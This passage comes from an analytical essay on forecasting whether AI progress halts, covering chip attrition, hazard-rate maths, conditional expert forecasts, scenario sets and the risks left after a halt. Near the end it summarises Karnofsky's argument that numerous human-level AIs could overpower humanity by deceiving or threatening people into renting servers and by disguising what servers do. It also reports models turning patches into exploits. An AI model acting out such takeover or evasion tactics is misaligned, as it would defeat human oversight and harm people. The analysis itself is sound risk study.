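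These rates come from young chips, which may eventually wear out together. In their accounts, Alphabet assumes its servers last six years, and Amazon assumes five for some of its own. Those figures estimate how long a server is worth owning when better ones are on sale, so they probably understate how long it could physically work. The last column of the table takes six years as a pessimistic limit. It also assumes capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year, so 60 per cent of it was less than a year old when production stopped.

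| Years since the last new chip | Capacity left if 9% fail a year | If 3% fail a year | If every chip fails at six years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 62% | 86% | 60% |
| 10 | 39% | 74% | 0% |
| 20 | 15% | 54% | 0% |

Even the 15 per cent in the first column would be a great deal of computing. Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, of which 2.3 million would remain after twenty years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and an H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the training run needed the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s for a year. The remaining 2.3 million could repeat it in a week if someone could bring them together and power them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

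Random failures alone would thus leave the best existing models usable for decades, although far fewer people could use them at once. Wear is the main danger, but owners could delay it by running chips slower and cooler, keeping some in storage and taking parts from broken servers. The two Voyager space probes were still working with their original computers after 45 years, but those computers were much simpler and ran far cooler than an AI data centre. A ten-year gap in production would probably leave some capability at today's frontier level, while a fifty-year gap might leave none.

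### Whether people could uninvent AI

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view that no technology can be. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing. Calculations and computer programs could not fully predict whether a new design would work. Newcomers learned this judgement from experienced colleagues. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people who had it would retire or die without passing it on, and anyone who then wanted a nuclear weapon would have to repeat much of the original invention.

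The history of later weapons programmes supports the view that written information is not enough to build a bomb. The United States took about three years to build its first. Soviet scientists had detailed descriptions of it from spies, yet did not test a copy until August 1949, four years after the American bombs fell on Japan. Several British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. If written information had been enough, both countries should have been much faster than the Americans.

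One objection is that these countries also had to produce plutonium, which requires reactors and chemical plants no matter how much the designers know. Another comes from an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory between 1964 and 1967. A few young physicists with no weapons experience designed an implosion bomb from public information, and the laboratory judged the design credible. They never built it, so the experiment tested design but not manufacture. Designers in a future programme would also have better computers and would know that such weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinvention could be easier than the original invention, and claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense.

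A later case strongly supported their argument. Around 2000, the United States decided to refurbish its W76 warheads and needed more of a secret material called Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the weapons agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had left. Relearning the process delayed the programme by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Los Alamos scientists later explained that modern equipment had removed an impurity that the material needed and that the original makers had not known about. The United States recovered the ability only because it still had a nuclear weapons industry and plenty of money.

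The argument applies poorly to finished AI models. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run an exact copy of a model without knowing how its makers trained it, whereas nobody can duplicate a bomb by copying a file. The capability would be lost only if every copy, or every suitable computer, disappeared. Existing models can also explain much of the published research and write code, so they would help people relearn what retired researchers knew.

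It applies better to training the next frontier model, which needs skills that companies keep secret and staff pass on at work. It applies best to making advanced chips, a physical process in which an unnoticed impurity can matter as much as it did for Fogbank. A long ban on frontier training could therefore leave people with the best models from just before the ban and nobody experienced enough to improve on them quickly. Under the definitions used here, that would be a halt that had become harder to end, and it would become a reversal only if the existing models also stopped working.

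### Documented losses

Complete drawings do not always preserve a skill. In the early 2010s, NASA engineers took apart an F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. They had the original documents, but found that the builders in the 1960s had adjusted each engine by hand without recording everything they did. The engineers scanned the parts and successfully fired one section of the engine in 2013. People still knew how to make rockets, but the ability to send people to the Moon had lapsed because NASA stopped paying for it.

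Older losses lasted much longer. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how the potter's wheel vanished from Britain in the fifth century, after Roman rule ended, and did not return for nearly 300 years. Potters elsewhere in Europe still used it, so the knowledge existed, but Britain no longer had the towns and trade that had supported skilled potters.

Tasmanians may have lost skills without any sudden collapse. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 8,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and eating scaly fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a population of about 4,000 was too small to keep difficult skills going, because pupils usually fall short of the best teacher and a small group produces few who do better. Other researchers reply that Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed. If Henrich is right, preserving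 a skill depends on how many people practise it as well as on the records they keep. A halt that reduced frontier AI research to a few small teams would then be riskier than its length alone suggests.

AI methods are much less likely to be lost on the scale seen in Roman Britain, because they can be copied electronically. Electronic copies protect chip making less, because it depends, as Roman pottery did, on many specialised trades and on customers who can pay for them.

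### Mistaking a reversible decision for a reversible pause

The effects of a pause may last much longer than the pause itself, even though forecasters sometimes call it reversible because the people who ordered it can cancel the order. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. Builders later finished two at the Vogtle site in Georgia about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. An incomplete design caused some of the trouble, but so did a shortage of workers and suppliers with recent experience, which approving a reactor could not restore.

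The same mistake can also make forecasters overestimate the delay a pause causes. If they move every later milestone back by the length of the pause, they ignore the chips that accumulate during it. The delay can differ greatly between two halts that each last two years and end on a single day. In the first, a ban stops training and algorithmic research while chip buying continues at the old rate. Effective compute ends up about 11 months behind its old path. In the second, a blockade cuts off new chips and the crisis stops research too. With 9 per cent of chips failing each year, effective compute ends up about 25 months behind, even if growth returns to its old rate at once, and further behind if the factories need repairs.

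Forecasts that get this wrong usually give a date for the end of the pause and then continue the old trend line. A better forecast estimates what will have happened by that date to the weights, researchers, chips and factories, and to the lead over rivals who did not stop. Anthropic can start its next training run whenever it chooses, but if a competitor overtakes it before then, starting the run will not by itself restore the lead.

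## Combining the estimates into one forecast

To estimate when a particular capability will arrive, a forecaster starts with a forecast that assumes no halts, then adds a hazard rate for lasting halts and a separate rate and average length for temporary ones. The result is a mixture, which is an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

### The mixture calculation

A lasting halt prevents a capability only if the halt begins first. The forecaster therefore takes the chance that the capability would arrive in each year without a halt, multiplies it by the chance that no lasting halt has begun by then, and adds up the years:

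P(T) = Σ f(t) × e^(−ht)

Here P(T) is the chance of arrival by year T, f(t) is the chance of arrival in year t without halts, and h is the hazard rate of lasting halts. If the capability also has a constant hazard rate of arriving, a, the sum becomes:

P(T) = a/(a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a + h)T))

Suppose a capability would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving within five years if there were no lasting halt, which makes a equal to (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139 a year. Suppose also that lasting halts have a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year, the top of the range from the history of other technologies. The chance of the capability arriving within five years then falls only to 46 per cent. But a lasting halt comes first in 0.04/(0.139 + 0.04) = 22 per cent of cases, and in those cases the capability never arrives.

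The five-year figure falls by only 4 points, even though a lasting halt has an 18 per cent chance of beginning within five years. The drop is small because in some of those cases the capability arrives before the halt, and in others it would have taken more than five years anyway.

The table adds a case in which most halts are temporary. They begin at a rate of 3 per cent a year and last three years on average, with a constant chance of ending.

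| Halts assumed | Arrives within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| Lasting halts at 4% a year | 46% | 65% | 75% | 78% |
| Lasting halts at 1% a year, temporary ones at 3% | 47% | 70% | 87% | 93% |

In the last two rows, halts begin equally often and the five-year chances are nearly the same, but the chances of the capability never arriving are 22 and 7 per cent. For a long-range forecast, it is therefore worth putting as much effort into estimating how long halts last as how often they start.

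A temporary halt should be measured by the delay it causes, which was about 11 months for the two-year ban described earlier and 25 months for the two-year blockade.

Whether a halt counts as lasting depends on the end date of the forecast. The plateaus in AI Impacts' collection lasted 21 years on average. A halt of that length starting in 2028 would outlast a forecast to 2040 but would be temporary in a forecast to 2080. The 22 per cent in the example means "never" only if halts never end. A forecaster who takes the rate from AI Impacts' collection should usually read such a figure as "not for decades".

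### Longer forecasts carry more risk

The more years of progress a capability needs, the more likely it is that a halt will come first. The next table applies the same formula to capabilities that need different numbers of years.

| Even chance of arrival without halts | Chance by that date with lasting halts at 4% a year | Chance of never arriving at 4% a year | Chance of never arriving at 1% a year |
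|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 48% | 10% | 3% |
| Within 5 years | 46% | 22% | 7% |
| Within 20 years | 36% | 54% | 22% |
| Within 50 years | 24% | 74% | 42% |

The chance of a lasting halt hardly affects a forecast of AI in 2028, but it can't be ignored when forecasting a capability that is probably decades away. For that longer forecast, whether the chance is set at 1 or 4 per cent a year may matter more than any detail of the forecast without halts.

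These figures assume that the capability could arrive at any time, but some capabilities need a long series of steps. If a capability needs exactly 20 years of uninterrupted work, and the annual hazard of a halt is 4 per cent, its chance of arriving is e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. That is close to the 46 per cent chance of ever arriving in the table's 20-year case, so the conclusion does not depend much on the assumption of a constant arrival rate.

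A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should calculate the chance of a lasting halt under each possible rate, then average the results. If rates of 1 and 4 per cent a year are equally likely, this gives a 63 per cent chance of a lasting halt within 50 years. Using the average rate of 2.5 per cent gives 71 per cent, which is too high because each year without a halt makes the lower rate more likely.

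### Causes that come together

In the earlier calculations of effective compute, losing just one of investment, chip supply and algorithmic research usually slowed progress without stopping it, so a forecaster may want the chance of losing all three. Suppose their chances of failing in the next ten years are 10, 5 and 10 per cent. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.05 per cent.

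A war over Taiwan could cause chip supply, investment and research to fail together. Suppose chip supply has a 5 per cent chance of failing, investment collapses in 80 per cent of the cases where it does, and research then stalls in half of those. The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 per cent, which is 40 times as high as the estimate that treats the failures as independent.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes some of these links in its notes on how it built a set of AI scenarios. It lists disruption of Taiwan's chip supply and a global economic crisis as separate drivers, but says the first could trigger the second. Either would slow the growth of computing power, and an economic crisis would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money.

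Treating linked causes as independent can also make a halt look too likely. If three independent causes each had a 10 per cent chance of stopping progress, the chance of a halt would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If all three were effects of the same war and could only occur together, it would be 10 per cent.

A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by starting with the original events, such as a war, a crash or a treaty. For each one, they estimate the chance that it happens and the chance that, if it does, its combined effects stop progress. A crash caused by a war belongs in the estimate for wars, and the estimate for crashes should cover only those with other causes.

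### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many published forecasts already depend on a condition, which a forecaster has to identify before adding a hazard rate. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

One of the group's methods extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, puts the current uplift at 2 and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. He expects the uplift minus 1 to double every five months. That number has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

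Methods based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three methods extend recent trends, so they would all be wrong if the trends stopped. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence against a halt.

In its mid-2026 update, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Comparing an old forecast with a new one could therefore mislead a reader even if the forecasters' views of the technology hadn't changed.

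Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gives an Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. We can remove the condition by counting from the start of 2027 and assuming that the probability is spread evenly within each period. An annual hazard rate of 4 per cent for lasting halts then lowers his figures to 57 and 73 per cent, and a rate of 1 per cent to 59 and 78 per cent.

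The 1 per cent rate is probably closer to what Halstead's forecast leaves out. The group's model gave 70 and nearly 90 per cent, and Halstead lowered those figures partly to allow for unknown problems and the possibility that making AI reliable and aligned would become a bottleneck. Eli Lifland, the third forecaster, similarly allowed for a shortage of data. Their forecasts therefore already include some chance of a technical stall, so the extra hazard rate should cover only causes they excluded, such as a treaty or a compulsory slowdown.

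### Forecasts that assume arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a different condition for its forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which come from LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts. To qualify as AGI, a system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it matches.

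The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The dates assume that this happens, so a reader has to multiply the conditional probabilities by 0.8:

| AGI exists by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The chance by 2050, the widely quoted median, is therefore roughly 40 per cent. On these figures, it would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

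This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' combined forecasts. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 95, 80 and 50 per cent. If it does, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 80, 20 and 50 per cent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the experts' combined forecasts are 76, 16 and 25 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. To get that figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median.

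Slow progress alone could explain the experts' figures, so the remaining 20 per cent is not their estimate of a lasting halt. A constant 2.1 per cent chance of arrival each year from 2026, with no halts, gives a cumulative chance of 40 per cent by 2050 and 79 per cent by 2100. To estimate the chance of a halt, the institute would need to ask about it directly.

The wording also makes the 80 per cent a forecast of what a panel will agree on. Panel members could still disagree about whether AGI exists long after AI has transformed many occupations, or they could agree that it exists before every occupation meets the definition. The institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had presented answers to a survey question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

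### Semi-informative priors

Some forecasts have no trend to extend and no closely comparable cases. For these, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed semi-informative priors in a 2021 report on when AGI might arrive. The method treats each year since the field began as a trial that could have succeeded. The forecaster chooses the probability of success in the first trial, and lowers the estimate after each failure:

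Chance in the next trial = 1/(1/p + n)

Here p is the chance of success in the first trial and n is the number of failures so far. If p is 1/300 and the trials began in 1956, the chance of success after 64 failures is 1/364, or about 0.3 per cent a year. The chance of success at some point in the following 16 years is about 4 per cent.

The same formula can estimate the hazard rate of a halt if a "success" is a year in which progress halts. Modern deep learning has gone about 14 years, since 2012, without a clear halt. If the chance of a halt was 4 per cent in the first year, it is now 1/(25 + 14), or 2.6 per cent. The chance of at least one halt in the next ten years is 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if the rate had stayed at 4 per cent.

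The answer depends heavily on the first-year figure. Starting at 1 per cent gives an 8 per cent chance over the next ten years, and starting at 10 per cent gives 30 per cent. Lindy's law is more extreme because it depends almost entirely on the trend's age. A forecaster using semi-informative priors can set the starting point from other technologies and then give some weight to AI's own record.

Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort or computing instead of by calendar time, which is useful for modelling halts. If each trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system, a chip blockade stops new trials, and the estimated chance of AGI stops rising until training runs grow again. The forecaster doesn't need to subtract a separate delay for the blockade.

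### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and think tanks often describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five and puts their likelihoods outside its scope. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided not to.

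Their weakest cases are quite different from each other:

| Scenario set | Capability in the weakest case | Main causes | Scenarios with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | About level from soon after 2025 until 2030 | Limits of current methods, no major innovation, or lost investment | One of four |
| Government Office for Science | Still rising, but more slowly after 2028 | Too little computing or data, limits of current designs, or conflict | None of five |
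| Centre for Future Generations | Levels off by late 2026 and stalls in 2028 | Too little good data, unreliable AI agents and lost investment | One of ten endings |

Hobbs and colleagues quantify the stalled case by assuming that AI levels off at double the task length it could manage in 2025. For software, that was about four hours at a 50 per cent success rate. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. In their slower scenario, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, and AI reaches 48-hour tasks by mid-2030. By November 2026, recent models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week of about 40 hours.

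These comparisons mix different sets of tasks, but the gaps are large enough to show that the levels in both scenarios are out of date. A halt could still begin from today's higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then plateau. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the scenarios of slower or continued progress, though some also considered a halt plausible.

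The Government Office for Science scores AI capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, but even a score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than today's. In both scenarios with that score, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a program can check the answers. Testing a policy against all five scenarios therefore doesn't test it against a halt. The office does suggest separate exercises on trends that people expect to continue but that might not, and a department could include a halt in those.

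The health department narrowed the range further by assuming high AI capability and using only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It reasoned that the main question for the health service is how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. This is a reasonable way to look for the pressures that very capable AI would create, but it cannot show whether the health service would waste money by planning around AI that never arrives.

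The Centre for Future Generations gives the most detailed scenario of a halt. A leading company tries to escape the plateau in 2027 with a training run five times as large as any public model's. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI share prices crash and companies stop training larger models, but existing AI keeps spreading and getting cheaper. In the other, the run succeeds and the plateau ends. A research collective later breaks the safeguards of a freely available rival model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. Because the same plateau can lead to either ending, people living through one may not know whether it will last.

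Leaving out probabilities has some advantages. Nobody can estimate the chance of a detailed story well, and officials who see a low figure might ignore a case they could cheaply prepare for. A department can also find out that a plan would fail during a halt without first agreeing whether a halt is 3 or 13 per cent likely.

Leaving out probabilities becomes a problem when the department has to choose a plan. If a plan works well in four futures and badly in one, its value depends on how likely the bad one is. Without probabilities, readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely. That would imply a 25 per cent chance of a halt from Hobbs and colleagues' set, 10 per cent from the Centre for Future Generations' endings and zero from the government's. Those differences come from how the writers grouped the futures, and nobody offered them as estimates. At 1 to 4 per cent a year, the chance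 that a halt begins between December 2026 and mid-2030 is about 3 to 13 per cent. Weights in that range would be easier to defend than any of the three implied figures.

### Updating after six quiet months

New evidence should change the mixture. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader among AI models from February 2024 to June 2026, or about 0.6 a month. Suppose the next six months pass without one. If changes happen independently at the old rate, the expected number is 3.6, and the chance of none is e^(−3.6), or about 3 per cent.

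Bayes' rule combines this with the forecaster's earlier estimate. Suppose they had put the chance that progress had halted at 10 per cent, and a halt would make a quiet six months certain. The new probability is:

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027) = 0.80

The chance thus rises from 10 to 80 per cent. This is a very large change for six months of evidence, and it depends on several doubtful assumptions.

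One assumption is that changes of leader are independent. AI companies often respond to each other's releases, and several may get new chips at about the same time, so the changes tend to cluster. If they came in clusters of three, with 0.2 clusters a month, the average rate would be the same but the chance of a quiet six months would be 30 per cent. Six quiet months would then raise the probability of a halt only from 10 to 27 per cent.

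Companies might also be withholding their best models. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all the leading developers would do so for six months while their research continued. Even if changes were independent, there would then be a 22 per cent chance of a quiet six months without a halt, and the new probability of a halt would be 33 per cent. The count should include cases in which a company beats its own record, because otherwise one company could keep extending its lead without adding to the count.

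| What the forecaster assumes about progress without a halt | Chance of six quiet months | Probability of a halt, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent changes of leader | 3% | 80% |
| Changes in groups of two | 17% | 40% |
| Changes in groups of three | 30% | 27% |
| Independent changes, with a 20% chance of withheld models | 22% | 33% |

If the leading companies all deliberately stopped work for six months, frontier capability might really stay level, but the halt could end as soon as they resumed. Suppose the original 10 per cent consisted of 2 per cent for a lasting halt and 8 per cent for a temporary one. A quiet six months is equally likely under either, so they keep the same proportions when the total rises to 80 per cent, at 16 and 64 per cent. The forecaster needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether companies have announced a pause or whether large training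 runs have finished with poor results.

The result also depends on the starting probability. At a hazard rate of 4 per cent a year, the chance that a halt begins in any particular six months is about 2 per cent. Starting from 2 per cent, the same quiet period brings the probability of a halt to 43 per cent, even if the changes are independent. A forecaster who watches for a quiet period and then starts from 10 per cent will often raise a false alarm, because on the old trend the chance of at least one six-month gap in five years is about 60 per cent.

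Disappointing test scores need the same caution. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a higher score on one benchmark than any model achieved. But between them, models had solved 87 per cent of the problems at least once, so chance may partly explain the lower score. Epoch concluded that forecasters as a group should not change their views much, but that individuals might need to, because those who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict higher scores.

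A result should change the forecast only to the extent that the competing explanations predicted different results. As with growth curves, the forecaster should write down in advance what they would expect to see under continued progress, withheld models, a pause and a ceiling.

### Quoting a conditional date as a plain forecast

Forecasters often drop the condition when they repeat someone else's date. Someone who writes "Experts expect AGI by 2050", for example, is reporting a chance of roughly 40 per cent as 50 per cent. The opposite mistake is to lower a forecast for a halt that the original forecaster had already allowed for, which would happen if someone applied the full historical rate to Halstead's figures.

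The first mistake usually shows up as probabilities that reach 100 per cent by the forecast's last date, leaving no chance that the capability arrives later or never. Another sign is that the text discusses the risk of a halt but the chart doesn't account for it. The second mistake is harder to see, because the reader has to check which setbacks the original forecast included. Readers can avoid both mistakes if a forecast states its condition, the probability that the condition holds, and the probability that the capability arrives if the condition fails.

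## Working out what a halt would do to the risks

A forecaster who allows for a halt also has to estimate how much danger would remain after it. That depends mostly on how capable AI is when progress stops. Three levels cover most of the range: the frontier of December 2026, about human level at everything a person can do on a computer, and well above human level. The table gives rough judgements of how four risks would change from today over the ten years after a halt.

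| Risk | Halt at today's level | Halt at about human level | Halt well above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Rises as capability spreads, then may fall where defenders can repair weaknesses | Rises further | Rises, unless the best AI protects people |
| Loss of human control | Stays low, with more small incidents | Rises | Rises most |
| Concentration of power | Falls among AI companies, rises for governments over citizens | Rises | Rises most, unless rivals catch up early |
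| Economic disruption | Rises slowly, perhaps after a crash | Rises sharply | Rises sharply |

A halt at today's level would make most of these risks lower than they would be with uninterrupted progress, but few would fall below where they are now, because existing AI would keep getting cheaper and reaching more people.

### How today's AI would spread

The estimate that a $1 billion workload would cost just under $1,000 after ten years is cautious, because it assumes that computing costs fall only fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because companies compete and serve their models more efficiently. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year, which is close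 to the assumed rate.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling costs. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). While progress continues, the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead. If performance reaches a ceiling, that effect fades but the access effect remains, so smaller developers catch up.

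Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, or nearly eight months. If the leaders halted and followers kept up their present pace, the followers would catch up within four to eight months. It might take them twice as long if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders, as in Gan's model of two rival countries.

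Open-weight models trail the frontier by a similar gap in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

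Software makers often publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, has already done this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. The next table shows how that cost would fall after a halt, assuming that computing accounts for all of it.

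| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion workload after 10 years | $1,000 attack after 5 years | $1,000 attack after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 4-fold | Just under $1,000 | $1 | 0.1 cents |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | $17,000 | $4 | 2 cents |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | $17 million | $130 | $17 |

The cause of the halt determines which row applies. A blockade of chip factories would leave at most the second row, and a treaty that banned research on algorithms as well as training would leave at most the third.

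Developers might also stop releasing weights once their models became dangerous enough. That would delay the spread without ending it, because training gets cheaper too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough for the training. A good gaming computer performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If algorithms improved threefold a year and chips 1.5-fold, a gaming computer bought about eight years from now could complete the run in one year, ignoring limits on memory and data.

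Nobody can reliably undo this spread. AISI points out that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer withdraw it, monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments could not verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted.

Cheap AI helps less with weapons that need hard-to-produce materials, such as nuclear weapons, than with those that don't, such as computer viruses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In that scenario, design work speeds up quickly, but physical limits still slow a country's production and processing of nuclear material.

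### What defenders and institutions gain

While AI keeps advancing, defenders can use the best closed models for several months before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A halt would end that head start. It would also stop attackers from acquiring new abilities, which probably matters more for software over several years.

An AI of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a program. Suppose it can find 1,000, and the maintainers use the same AI to repair 30 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After a year, only 14 would be left. If the frontier kept moving, each new model would expose flaws that the previous one had missed. Defenders have already begun this work. OpenAI's AI found nearly 1,000 flaws in Linux that could each give a user unauthorised control of a machine, and drafted repairs for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a jump in disclosed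 vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared.

But many computers never get the repairs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and that the company's chief executive thinks the same tools can stop millions of other attacks. A critic replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since a software company can repair its product long before every hospital installs the new version.

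Biology may favour the attacker more strongly, because human bodies can't be patched remotely as software can. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill described two defences that do not depend on better AI: screening wastewater for unknown viruses and using far-ultraviolet lamps to kill germs in the air. A halt would give governments time to test and install them, but people trying to design a pathogen would gain time too.

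Institutions would also still need to adapt to existing AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that today's models already require changes in how scientists check results, publish them, take credit for them and train newcomers. These changes would be easier to make if the models stopped changing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that the worst cyberattacks might never happen if AI stalled, but notes that current models already strain existing defences.

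A halt today would probably increase the risk from misuse for the first few years, then reduce it in fields where people can find and repair weaknesses. In biology, the risk could stay high for much longer.

### Control, power and jobs at today's level

Cheaper agents would cause more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because more people would run them with less care. A successful rebellion would be much harder. In the OECD's stalled scenario, which also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI in 2030 still makes things up and needs people to prompt it and review its work. AI with similar faults would struggle to carry out a long secret campaign, even if it could handle longer tasks than that scenario assumes. Researchers would also have years to study systems that were no longer changing.

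Leading AI companies would lose much of their technical advantage as others caught up. Pilz and colleagues caution that these companies could stay dominant in other ways, such as through economies of scale and products that gain value as more people use them. Governments would gain power over their citizens even without the best models. In the fictional timeline *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), China's government orders social media companies to generate personalised content that favours the state, using models well behind the American frontier.

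If AI progress halted, the first economic harm could be large losses for investors who had bet on much better models. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) lists speculative investment among the strains on AI's growth because it makes AI markets and start-ups unstable, as in a bubble. Job losses would come more gradually, as falling costs made it worthwhile to automate work that today's AI can do only at a high price.

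### Karnofsky's argument about human-level AI

Even if AI never exceeded human intelligence, it could still greatly outnumber people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that this would be enough to overpower humanity. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to do so and cooperate with each other.

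He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, which could soon raise their number into the billions.

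People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need servers that people couldn't reach. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could use money, deception or threats to get people to rent property and computers for them. The AIs could also make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. From a safe base they could design weapons, build robots and break into other computer systems.

He also answers several objections. AIs without bodies could operate machines remotely or recruit human helpers. A balance of power between companies and countries would not protect people if the AIs cooperated with each other instead of with their owners. There would probably be warning signs, but he points out that revolutions have them too, and fighting can still break out quickly.

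The size of the first population of AIs depends on how much more computing it takes to train an AI than to run it. Suppose one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a rough estimate for a human brain that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The computing used for a training run of 10³⁰ operations could then run about 320 million copies for a year. A training run the size of Grok 4's uses enough computing to run only about 160,000, the workforce of one large company. If developers reached human level with far less computing than Cotra expected, the owner of the first such AI could therefore run far fewer copies.

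That would help for only a few years. At 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, the world's AI chips of January 2026 could run about 60 million copies. If the cost of running a copy then fell by a factor of four each year and spending stayed level, the copies could outnumber people in about four years. In a later interview on 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky put the potential number at tens or hundreds of billions, enough for machines to do most of the world's thinking.

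### Replies to Karnofsky

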